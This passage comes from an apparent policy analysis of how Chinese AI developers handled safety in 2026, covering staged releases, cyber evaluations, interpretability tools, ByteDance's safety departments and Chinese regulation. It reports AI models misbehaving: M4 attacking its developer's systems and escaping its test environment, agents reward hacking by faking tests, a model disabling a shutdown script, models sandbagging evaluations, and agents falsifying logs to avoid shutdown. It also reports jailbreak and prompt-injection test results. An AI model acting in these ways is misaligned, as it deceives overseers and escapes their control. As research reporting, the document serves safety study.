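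Moonshot has since begun to restrict Kimi's use for cyber offence, according to a 29 October brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Ma also lists Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that have reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse. Moonshot can apply such limits to its own service and build them into future models, but it cannot add them to the K3 weights it has already released. Anyone who downloaded K3 in the previous three months still has the earlier version, and other firms may host it.

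### What MiniMax withheld

MiniMax went further than either of them. It launched M4 as a paid service on 3 December 2026 without publishing the weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, reports that the company will publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

MiniMax also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved institutions. It did so because of what M4 had done in tests, including attacking MiniMax's own systems. According to Ma, the model also found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, concludes that these abilities were so dangerous that MiniMax had to act before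 the public release.

Ma describes the recipients of the withheld abilities as "compliant domestic research institutions", so the programme excludes foreign defenders. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for the software they maintain. Safety may not be the only reason for the domestic limit, since China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end the publication of weights.

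MiniMax has also kept a second model, MIM, inside the company. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported that on 20 November the company published attacks MIM had found on several encryption schemes, with papers and code. The model also solved 55 previously unsolved puzzles in a public code-breaking challenge. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) notes that qualified researchers can request access by email, but MiniMax offers neither weights nor a paid service.

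MiniMax could reasonably withhold a code-breaking model and still publish the attacks it produced. The attacks work on competition entries and research designs, not on the standard methods that protect banks and websites, and other cryptographers need the attack code to check the results. The model, however, could find attacks on something more important. MiniMax may also have ordinary reasons to keep MIM internal, since every developer has experimental models that it never sells.

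The limits differ a good deal in how long they last:

| Model | What the company held back | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The version without cyber safeguards, from everyone but vetted organisations | Still in force when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The weights | About two weeks |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The most sensitive cyber functions, from unverified users | No end date, but Z.ai cannot enforce it on downloaded copies |
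| Kimi (Moonshot) | Help with cyberattacks | In place since October at the latest, after K3's weights were public |
| M4 (MiniMax) | The weights | Until evaluations finish, which MiniMax hopes will take weeks |
| M4 Cyber edition (MiniMax) | The full cyber abilities, from everyone but approved institutions | No end date |

### What outside tests found

Chinese models' safeguards were very weak in 2025 and had improved unevenly by mid-2026. In an evaluation CAISI published in September 2025, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

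GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test the following July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The testers put the requests to the model directly, then again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. The requests and jailbreaks may differ from those in the DeepSeek evaluation, so comparing the results does not measure the improvement exactly, but differences between the tests alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

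The same model, GLM-5.2, never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing exploits. Each task could run for up to 300 turns, and CAISI measured how far a model got before its safeguards stopped it. GLM-5.2's training had taught it to recognise a malicious request, but not to refuse the technical work an attacker would want done.

One argument for leaving that work open is that defenders do it too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping. A stricter GLM-5.2 might not have helped either. American labs address this problem by verifying who the user is, which works only while the developer controls access.

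GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether and how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows weaker refusals but not how much the answers would help a user.

GLM-5.2 did best on agent security. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried got the model to follow hidden instructions. Attacks tailored to each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against the closed American ones. Customers want this kind of protection for themselves, which may explain the better result.

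CAISI tested the downloaded weights without any filters that Z.ai may use on its service, but tested the American models with all their public safeguards on. The results may therefore understate the protection on Z.ai's website.

Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop offensive work, but the model was less able to do it. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

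The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into completely. The attack had 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets would be harder.

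GLM-5.3 made weak safeguards more worrying because it narrowed the gap in ability with American models. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview with its filters off. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart, so the comparison is probably fair. Four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is roughly as good at building attacks, and then let anyone download it.

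Concordia AI, which scores Chinese and foreign models on its own monitoring platform, found a similar pattern across the industry. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Safeguards can improve while the overall danger grows, for example if a model refuses twice as often but becomes five times as useful to an attacker when it does answer. The change of platform version could also account for some of the rise.

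### Was the delay marketing?

A sceptic would say that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 by calling it dangerous. The company announced the delay together with a score higher than that of Anthropic's most restricted model, and its promise to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process" echoed the language of Project Glasswing. Z.ai also had reason to impress investors, because it had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was planning a second listing in Shanghai. By CAISI's figures, the company was worth about $65 billion in July and had revenue of $105 million in 2025.

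The timetable also supports the sceptic. Z.ai named an approximate release date before the evaluation was over, although the result of an evaluation that might lead a company to withhold a model should not be decided in advance. It then published the weights without the findings. If the partners had discovered a serious problem, outsiders would not know whether Z.ai had fixed it.

However, the delay put Z.ai at some disadvantage, because rival open models come out every few weeks and developers who wanted to run GLM-5.3 themselves had to wait or use another model. The new safeguards also took work, whether or not they were effective. Z.ai also admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, which would be an unusual thing to say in an advertisement.

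Z.ai could have wanted both to test its model and to gain publicity, and critics also accused Anthropic of seeking publicity with Mythos. But outsiders could check more of what Anthropic did. Anthropic gave its model to a government institute that published its own findings, and kept the restrictions after the publicity had faded. Z.ai's delay ended on time and produced no public evidence about its safeguards. The delay was probably a real evaluation that Z.ai did not expect to change its plans, and also good publicity.

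M4 is harder to dismiss as marketing, because MiniMax sells a weaker product than it could, and customers who want the missing abilities cannot get them by waiting two weeks. The company can still profit from the story that the full model is too dangerous to sell, but it gives up more to do so.

### What is left after the weights are public

The more serious objection to a staged release is that nobody can recall open weights once they are published. Z.ai's request filters and monitoring don't cover copies that other people run, and CAISI warns that those people can circumvent an open-weight model's safeguards, however robust they are. The "trusted access" programme has the same weakness, because verifying users of the hosted model achieves little if an unverified user can download it and remove the refusals.

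Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a version of this argument three days after the launch. He warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement. He was an awkward person to make the argument, because OpenAI competes with Z.ai and its own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, but neither fact shows that the argument is wrong.

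Z.ai replies that defenders need these tools as much as attackers do, and that a few closed companies should not decide which defenders get them. Along with GLM-5.3, it announced "Open Source Shield", a programme to check selected open-source projects for flaws and give their maintainers access to the model. This would help volunteers whom Glasswing left out. But Z.ai could give maintainers access through its own service without publishing any weights, so the programme is a stronger argument for wide access than for open release.

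A delay can still give defenders time. GLM-5.3 appeared 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the delay added another 14 days, or about 11%, to that head start. Two weeks is enough for a well-run software project to fix a flaw the model has found, but many companies that use the software will take longer to install the fix. A longer delay would help them more, but it would also be worse for Z.ai.

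The wait before release is also the last chance to decide against it, but that matters only if someone has the authority to do so and a reason to use it. DeepSeek's December policy describes such a decision for its most advanced models, while Z.ai has not described any result that would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

Removing the ability itself, which DeepSeek's policy favours for its L2 models, would answer the objection best. MiniMax's weakened M4 may come close to this, depending on how the company weakened it. If MiniMax only trained the model to refuse, or put a filter in front of it, the published weights will still contain the full ability. If it removed the knowledge, a determined user would have to train the skills back in, at some expense. Once the weights are published, outside testers can measure how much hacking ability they contain and how much it costs to restore it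 through further training.

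## Do Chinese companies pay for interpretability research and safety staff?

Some Chinese companies pay for interpretability research and safety staff, but few figures are public, and most of the published work also improves their products. Alibaba's Qwen team released a large set of interpretability tools in May 2026. In September, DeepSeek published a paper describing how its AI agents cheat during training. ByteDance set up a safety and alignment department in October and advertised for ten researchers.

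### What counts as safety investment

When American executives talk about investing in safety, they usually mean paying their own researchers to prevent serious harm from their most advanced models, even if the work earns nothing for years, as with Anthropic's early interpretability research.

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A department with that word in its name may study deception in models, protect customer data or remove forbidden content. Content control is a large part of the work. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that the internet regulator's safety tests for AI models depend substantially on the Communist Party's definition of safety. ChinAI describes a joint test in which CAICT and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, found sensitive categories in 6% of R1's reasoning and called this a "new type of content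 security risk". Hiring more staff to remove such material does not add to a company's work on severe risks.

Much of China's research on severe risks comes from universities and state-backed institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. The response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026, followed this pattern. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced a security audit tool for it, and CAICT and researchers from two universities disclosed a flaw and wrote a patch. Tsinghua University and Ant Group, the only company in the group, published a security framework. This research is useful, but it does not show how much the developers of China's leading models spend on safety research.

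### Alibaba's tools for looking inside Qwen

Alibaba has published the most substantial interpretability work of the six companies. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret.

One of the seven models, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers, few of which are meaningful on their own. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of about 65,000 features and rebuilds each list from only 50 or 100 of them. Researchers can work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

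In one test, a Qwen model that was answering in English slipped into Chinese. The researchers ranked the active features by strength and found that number 6159, which represents Chinese, was unusually strong. They suppressed it, and the Chinese text disappeared. The change to the model's internal state is simple:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

Here *h* is the original state, *d* is the feature's direction, and *α* is the strength of the change. A negative *α* suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it.

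The team also made the correction permanent by penalising the unwanted feature during training. The share of responses that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in Qwen3-8B. Customers would welcome either improvement, but mixing languages is not a serious danger.

Two other experiments are closer to safety. In the first, the researchers built a detector for toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, they compared 2,000 toxic examples with 2,000 clean ones, picked the features that toxic text activated more often, and flagged any new text that activated one of them. In English, the detector scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic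 and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. A content-moderation department could use such a detector as easily as a safety team.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for safety-related features that the existing training examples never activated, generated new examples that activated them, and used these to train Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. All the models in the table also had the same general training.

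| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated without targeting features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated to target missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

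Deng and colleagues emphasise that the targeted examples did almost as well as a set of safety examples 15 times larger. But compared with 8,000 existing examples, the whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded.

The use that matters most for loss of control is checking a model's internal activity for deception or hidden objectives, which the researchers leave to future work. Most of their autoencoders are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes this limitation and adds that Google's comparable tools, Gemma Scope, cover more of a model's internal parts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests Alibaba's tools alongside Google's and OpenAI's, notes that Alibaba filtered out extreme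 values but did not give the exact threshold.

Outsiders could find these gaps because Alibaba gave the tools away. By the American executives' standard, Qwen-Scope partly counts as safety investment. Alibaba paid for interpretability research and shared it, but mostly to make its models easier to develop.

### Why the method could spread without a race

Alibaba's researchers built openly on American work. In 2023 Anthropic and an independent team led by Hoagy Cunningham published early studies of sparse autoencoders in language models, and OpenAI and Google later developed larger versions. Deng and colleagues cite all of this work. They also took a setting from OpenAI's paper, a weight of 1/32 on the part of training that keeps features from falling out of use. For the refusal experiment, they cite Anthropic's finding that a model has a concept of harmful content before it learns to refuse.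 They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write prompts and mainly GPT-3.5 to write the responses.

This is much clearer evidence of American influence than a similar heading in two risk policies, but it isn't evidence of competitive pressure. Alibaba's engineers could read the papers for free, including Anthropic's from 2023, and already had the models, data and computing power to try the method. They could expect it to reduce stray Chinese words in English answers whether or not any customer or recruit was comparing Alibaba with Anthropic.

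Universities, which have no customers, can adopt the same methods. In 2024, a team led from Fudan University released Llama Scope, a similar set of autoencoders for one of Meta's models. Individuals can also pass on methods, as Jiacai Liu did on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu by analysing what Anthropic's model cards disclose about cheating during training, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) then made the analysis available in English. An engineer at DeepSeek or Moonshot could learn from it in an evening.

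### DeepSeek's agents that learned to cheat

Reward hacking happens when a model earns its training score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives examples from AI agents. A coding agent may write the expected answers directly into a program so that it passes the tests. Another agent may call a search tool, as instructed, and then ignore the results and guess.

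DeepSeek acknowledged reward hacking in a paper that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-signed. According to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026), the company's agents already exploit loopholes and bypass the intended way of solving problems.

The paper describes DSec, the system that creates the sandboxes in which the agents train. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without affecting other machines. 克雷西 (2026), in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that DSec can create more than 5,000 sandboxes a second and run 380,000 at once. It offers four levels of isolation:

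- a simple function call, for tasks such as programming puzzles;
- a container, which gives the agent a working Linux environment;
- a lightweight virtual machine, for riskier work such as hacking exercises;
- a full virtual machine, for agents that operate Windows or macOS programs.

The system starts each round of training in a clean sandbox and discards it afterward, so an agent that damages its environment can't spoil the next attempt. Stronger isolation also makes it harder for an agent to reach the host computer, which matters because agents can escape, as MiniMax's M4 did from its test environment.

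Isolation alone does not stop reward hacking, because an agent can tamper with a test inside its sandbox and still collect the reward. The survey's general remedies are to reward good intermediate steps as well as the final result and to build tests that are harder to exploit. Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking in its October brief on AI safety in China, so at least one safety organisation considered them relevant to safety.

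DeepSeek would have a reason to work on reward hacking even if it had no interest in safety, because customers who pay for a coding agent want a program that works, not one that only passes the tests. A sandbox system of this size is also mainly an investment in more capable agents. But a model that learns to satisfy its grader by cheating may also cheat in situations where it does more harm, so this work can reduce a serious risk as well as improve the product.

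Outside studies confirm the problem but don't show whether DeepSeek has reduced it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that offered shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one 13.9% of the time, the highest rate. R1-Zero is an experimental model from January 2025, so its score is a poor guide to DeepSeek's current products. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, looks mainly at the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also finds that, across many models, those that cheat more on agent tasks make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that does not exist. Neither study compares DeepSeek's agents with and without the company's countermeasures.

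### What the safety index credits to Z.ai and Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with "some proactive safety research built into products" and with useful systems for responding to incidents and reducing threats from models used inside the company. This work costs money, and safety work on internal models is unusual because customers rarely see it.

The institute says that both Alibaba's Qwen model team and the company's security team work on safety. This division makes some sense, because the people who train a model can change how it behaves, while a security team can watch for abuse of the finished service. It also makes Alibaba's investment in safety harder to count, because a corporate security team has many duties unrelated to advanced AI. The institute also says that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

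Even so, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for existential safety, the area that includes technical safety research, support for outside researchers and internal monitoring. The institute told all three to do more research of their own and said leaving the matter entirely to government guidance would be "complete passivity". Meta, xAI and Mistral also got an F, and no company got higher than a D+.

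These grades predate DeepSeek's paper on agent training, and the institute did not grade ByteDance.

### ByteDance's two departments

ByteDance created two departments in 2026 whose names suggest safety work, but only one of them does much of it.

| | AI Data and Safety | Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| First reported | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Place in the company | Top level, alongside Seed, Flow and Douyin | Inside Seed, the AI research unit |
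| Head | Wang Yinglei, who previously ran platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok | Yan Lin, who reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui |
| Existing staff | Several data teams from across the company | The Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team |
| Main work | Finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for AI models | Safety tests, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring |

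The AI data and safety department that ByteDance set up in August mainly supplies training data, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026). TechNode describes its work similarly. The Chinese report also puts ByteDance's early-2026 data budget for coding models and world models, which simulate physical environments, at more than $10 million. That money goes toward making models more capable, so it shouldn't be counted as safety spending despite the department's name.

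The October department fits the American meaning much better. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the department will write specifications for how models should behave, address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and work on keeping agents within the limits users have authorised. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* relays a claim by the Shanghai news site The Paper that Seed is the first leading Chinese AI lab to have such a department. Other Chinese companies already had safety teams, so the claim depends on what counts as a separate department.

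ByteDance's Seed wants to hire ten researchers for a new AI safety team in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), they will work on safety training, automated searches for weaknesses, and tools to monitor and explain what models do. Seed also promises the team computing power comparable to that of its model-building teams. That promise may matter more than the ten jobs, since many safety experiments require researchers to train or run large models repeatedly.

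OpenAI's record is a reason for caution about ByteDance's promise of "comparable" computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. ByteDance's promise is vaguer, because "comparable" could mean the same total, the same amount per researcher or just access to the same machines.

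Seed gives a commercial reason for the work in its recruitment post, arguing that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. Amodei also argues that safety can help a company compete, so a commercial motive doesn't disqualify the investment. It matters more whether the team can pursue research that delays a product or makes it look bad. The team's head reports to the person in charge of Seed, whose main job is to build better models.

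### Headcounts and budgets

The only clear figure for safety hiring at any of the six companies is ten openings, which doesn't include staff who will transfer from other teams. Qwen-Scope lists 18 contributors, six of them core, but some probably spent most of their time on other projects. No public figures show how many people work on severe AI risks at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, or the size of any of the six companies' safety budgets.

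A company that publishes no figure may still have safety staff. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reports that DeepSeek ran frontier-risk tests without announcing them. Somebody had to design and run those tests, but outsiders can't tell whether that took two people for a month or a permanent team of 20.

American companies are more open about their research, but they don't routinely publish how much of their budget or workforce goes to safety either, so nobody can calculate a reliable ratio of American to Chinese spending. Even with totals, a comparison would require agreement on what counts as safety work. An engineer who stops a coding agent from faking its tests could count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another.

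## Were American labs the cause of the changes?

American labs supplied many of the ideas behind the changes at Chinese companies, but Chinese officials and the models' growing abilities better explain the timing. There is little evidence that any company acted because it feared losing ground to a safer American rival. The table applies the four tests of copying to the main changes.

| Change | Timing | Borrowed wording | Stated reason | Strongest other cause | Verdict on American influence | Confidence |
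|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Industry Alliance pledge, December 2024 | Seven months after Seoul | Close to the Seoul text | No rival named, though CAICT later cited Anthropic and OpenAI | The industry ministry | American ideas, which the Chinese state spread | High |
| GLM-5.3 delay, August 2026 | Four months after Mythos Preview | "Trusted access", an OpenAI term | Hacking skill grew faster than expected | The model's ability | Shaped the response but did not prompt it | Medium |
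| ByteDance's safety department, October 2026 | Three years after OpenAI's Preparedness team | "Preparedness" | Safety will decide whether companies can deploy models at scale | Official concern about loss of control | Probable, partly through recruitment | Low to medium |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Over three years after Anthropic's RSP | EU code, Shanghai framework, Chinese ethics rules | A jump in ability and research on systemic risk | Chinese and European rules | Mostly second-hand | Medium |

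The Alliance's pledge, the clearest case, resembles the Seoul commitments, which drew on American companies' frameworks. But 17 companies endorsed it on the same day, including state-owned telecoms groups that have little reason to care what foreign customers think of their AI. Competition would not have led all of them to endorse it at once. Officials had also already taken up the subject in September 2024, when a standards body issued China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, with what AI Safety in China called "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

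Moonshot answers to the same regulators as Z.ai and had seen the same American example, yet it released Kimi K3's weights on schedule in late July. K3 was much worse than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at building attacks, which is the most obvious reason why Z.ai waited and Moonshot did not. That does not explain the form of the delay, though. Z.ai first gave access to selected partners, much as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, and then widened it. OpenAI had launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, six months before Z.ai announced its own "trusted access".

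ByteDance's October department has an unusual name, and OpenAI has had a Preparedness team since October 2023. ByteDance is also recruiting in San Jose, where candidates can compare it with American labs. Of the four changes, only this one visibly connects companies in the two countries through one of Amodei's channels, researchers' preferences. But ByteDance has not said that recruits asked for such a team. Its August data department grew out of a data team from 2023, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), so it is not evidence either way.

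The timing of DeepSeek's risk policy is weak evidence that American labs prompted it. 程 points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced steps to slow down on the Tuesday of the same week, two days before the policy appeared. Two days is too little time to write a 12-page policy and set up a committee. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation of its V4 Pro model before the announcements, and Concordia published the results on 25 November.

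In an explanation of the changes reprinted by the National Business Daily, DeepSeek says that models have become much more capable and that a growing body of research points to systemic risks. It mentions no competitor or law. European law may still have mattered, because in August the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. But DeepSeek chose to use the wording of the EU's code. Following the code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

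### What Chinese regulators ask for

Since August 2023, developers of most public chatbots in China have had to assess their service's security and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2024 technical requirements call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 and refuse at least 95% of a separate list of forbidden questions.

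These rules got Chinese companies used to testing a model before launch. Anthropic's first RSP did not prompt them, since it came out a month after they took effect. But the rules deal mainly with forbidden content, so a company could pass without checking whether its model would help make a pathogen or resist being shut down.

The ethics review measures of 2 April 2026 explain one part of DeepSeek's policy well. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a further expert review. A draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception.

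The measures regulate "AI science and technology ethics", and DeepSeek's body is called the AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee. DeepSeek would have needed such a committee whatever American companies did. The published summary of the measures does not mention open weights, so DeepSeek itself probably decided to give the committee a veto over their release.

Official concern about severe risks is clearest in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the non-binding framework under the internet regulator's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence while holding back from new binding laws.

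Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, carried over from the 2025 version. TC260 describes models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also gives three examples from industry reports:

- a model that altered or disabled a shutdown script so that it could continue its task;
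- a model that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a better evaluation;
- a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score.

TC260 also compares open and closed models. It criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. With open models, users can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The 2025 version was vaguer. It warned that open models would help criminals train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying. DeepSeek's case for approving weights separately is close to the argument TC260 had made less than three months earlier.

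DeepSeek's tiers may also have Chinese origins. The framework calls for grading AI risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that officials may apply "tiered governance" to open weights. Neither source describes DeepSeek's method of ranking a model against its competitors.

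### How state testing adds pressure

CAICT has more influence over developers than its status as a think tank implies. It drafted the Alliance's pledge, collected the signatories' reports and tests their models. It also plans to help write the standards for the new ethics committees, and has considered opening a centre to carry out reviews for companies. A developer that does badly in CAICT's tests has good reason to fix the problem, even if the published results don't name it.

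State-affiliated testers were already looking at hacking before Mythos. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The Alliance has also run security tests aimed at cloud providers that host the OpenClaw agent. Before that, it drew up commitments on agent safety that 13 companies signed (AI Safety in China covers both).

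This testing explains a general interest in cyber safeguards better than it explains concern about loss of control. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. TC260 adopted its principle on loss of control before that ranking came out, so these tests are unlikely to have prompted it.

### Export rules that reach model weights

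On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies had to register any exports of these technologies from that day, and the public had until 15 November to comment. According to 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), an article by the financial news outlet Caixin, the draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters and of AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

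The draft is lenient on openness. Technology that is already public is exempt, and companies that publish more in future can get automatic licences, which the ministry describes as close to instant approval. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that selling access through an API or an app does not count as an export, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers does.

GLM-5.3's delay ended weeks before the notice, and the model's 753 billion parameters put it far below the size limit. But Z.ai may have seen the rules coming. In early July, five weeks before Z.ai announced the delay, Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, including open ones. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises the report and adds that officials were considering restrictions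 on funding for AI start-ups. Z.ai depends on investors and open releases, so it had good reason to appear careful that summer.

The draft fits MiniMax's behaviour better. MiniMax reserved M4's full hacking abilities for domestic institutions seven weeks after the ministry proposed to restrict exports of flaw-finding technology. But the draft doesn't explain why MiniMax also weakened the hosted version. Ordinary Chinese customers use that version, and it would not count as an export even if foreigners used it. M4's attack on MiniMax's own systems is a better explanation for that change.

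### When the models became dangerous

Z.ai said it was surprised by GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which is direct evidence that the model's capability was a cause of the changes. The company's own test results support this. Engineers who see a model more than double its score at building attacks can recognize the problem without hearing about it from an American company. MiniMax's engineers had an even clearer warning.

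Chinese universities were issuing similar warnings. AI Safety in China describes an experiment by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, who gave AI agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten leading models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. When shutdown seemed possible, some agents falsified logs and hid their errors. A Fudan University team found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate work.

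A model's capability alone does not adequately explain how its developer chose to handle the danger. A company with a dangerous model can delay it, weaken it, sell it only to approved users or release it anyway, and Chinese developers had nearly always released theirs. Several of the other options were familiar in 2026 because American companies had already tried them.

### The alarm over Mythos

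When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it revealed a new level of AI hacking ability and set an example by withholding the model. Beijing seems to have reacted mainly to the model's hacking ability.

In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Mythos as evidence that managing the risks of advanced AI had become a global issue. In its essay, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the think tank warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It did not present Anthropic's caution as a model for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also credits Mythos with putting AI safety back on the agenda between the Chinese and American governments.

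By July the concern extended to a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which RANE judged almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. When the export draft came out in October, the commerce ministry's spokesperson justified it by citing the danger of AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, especially if the technology reached "non-state actors". No official has publicly traced the draft to Mythos, so the evidence for a connection is the timing and the subject matter.

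The spokesperson also said that other major economies already controlled such exports and that China had drawn on international practice. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5. If Beijing was following an American example here, the example was Washington's export control, not Anthropic's policy.

This alarm counts as American influence, but it is weak evidence for a race to the top, because officials in Beijing would have had at least as much to fear if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. Anthropic's safety example did add to the alarm in one way. The company published what the model could do and gave it to outside testers, and a more secretive lab would have caused less alarm.

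### The talks between Washington and Beijing

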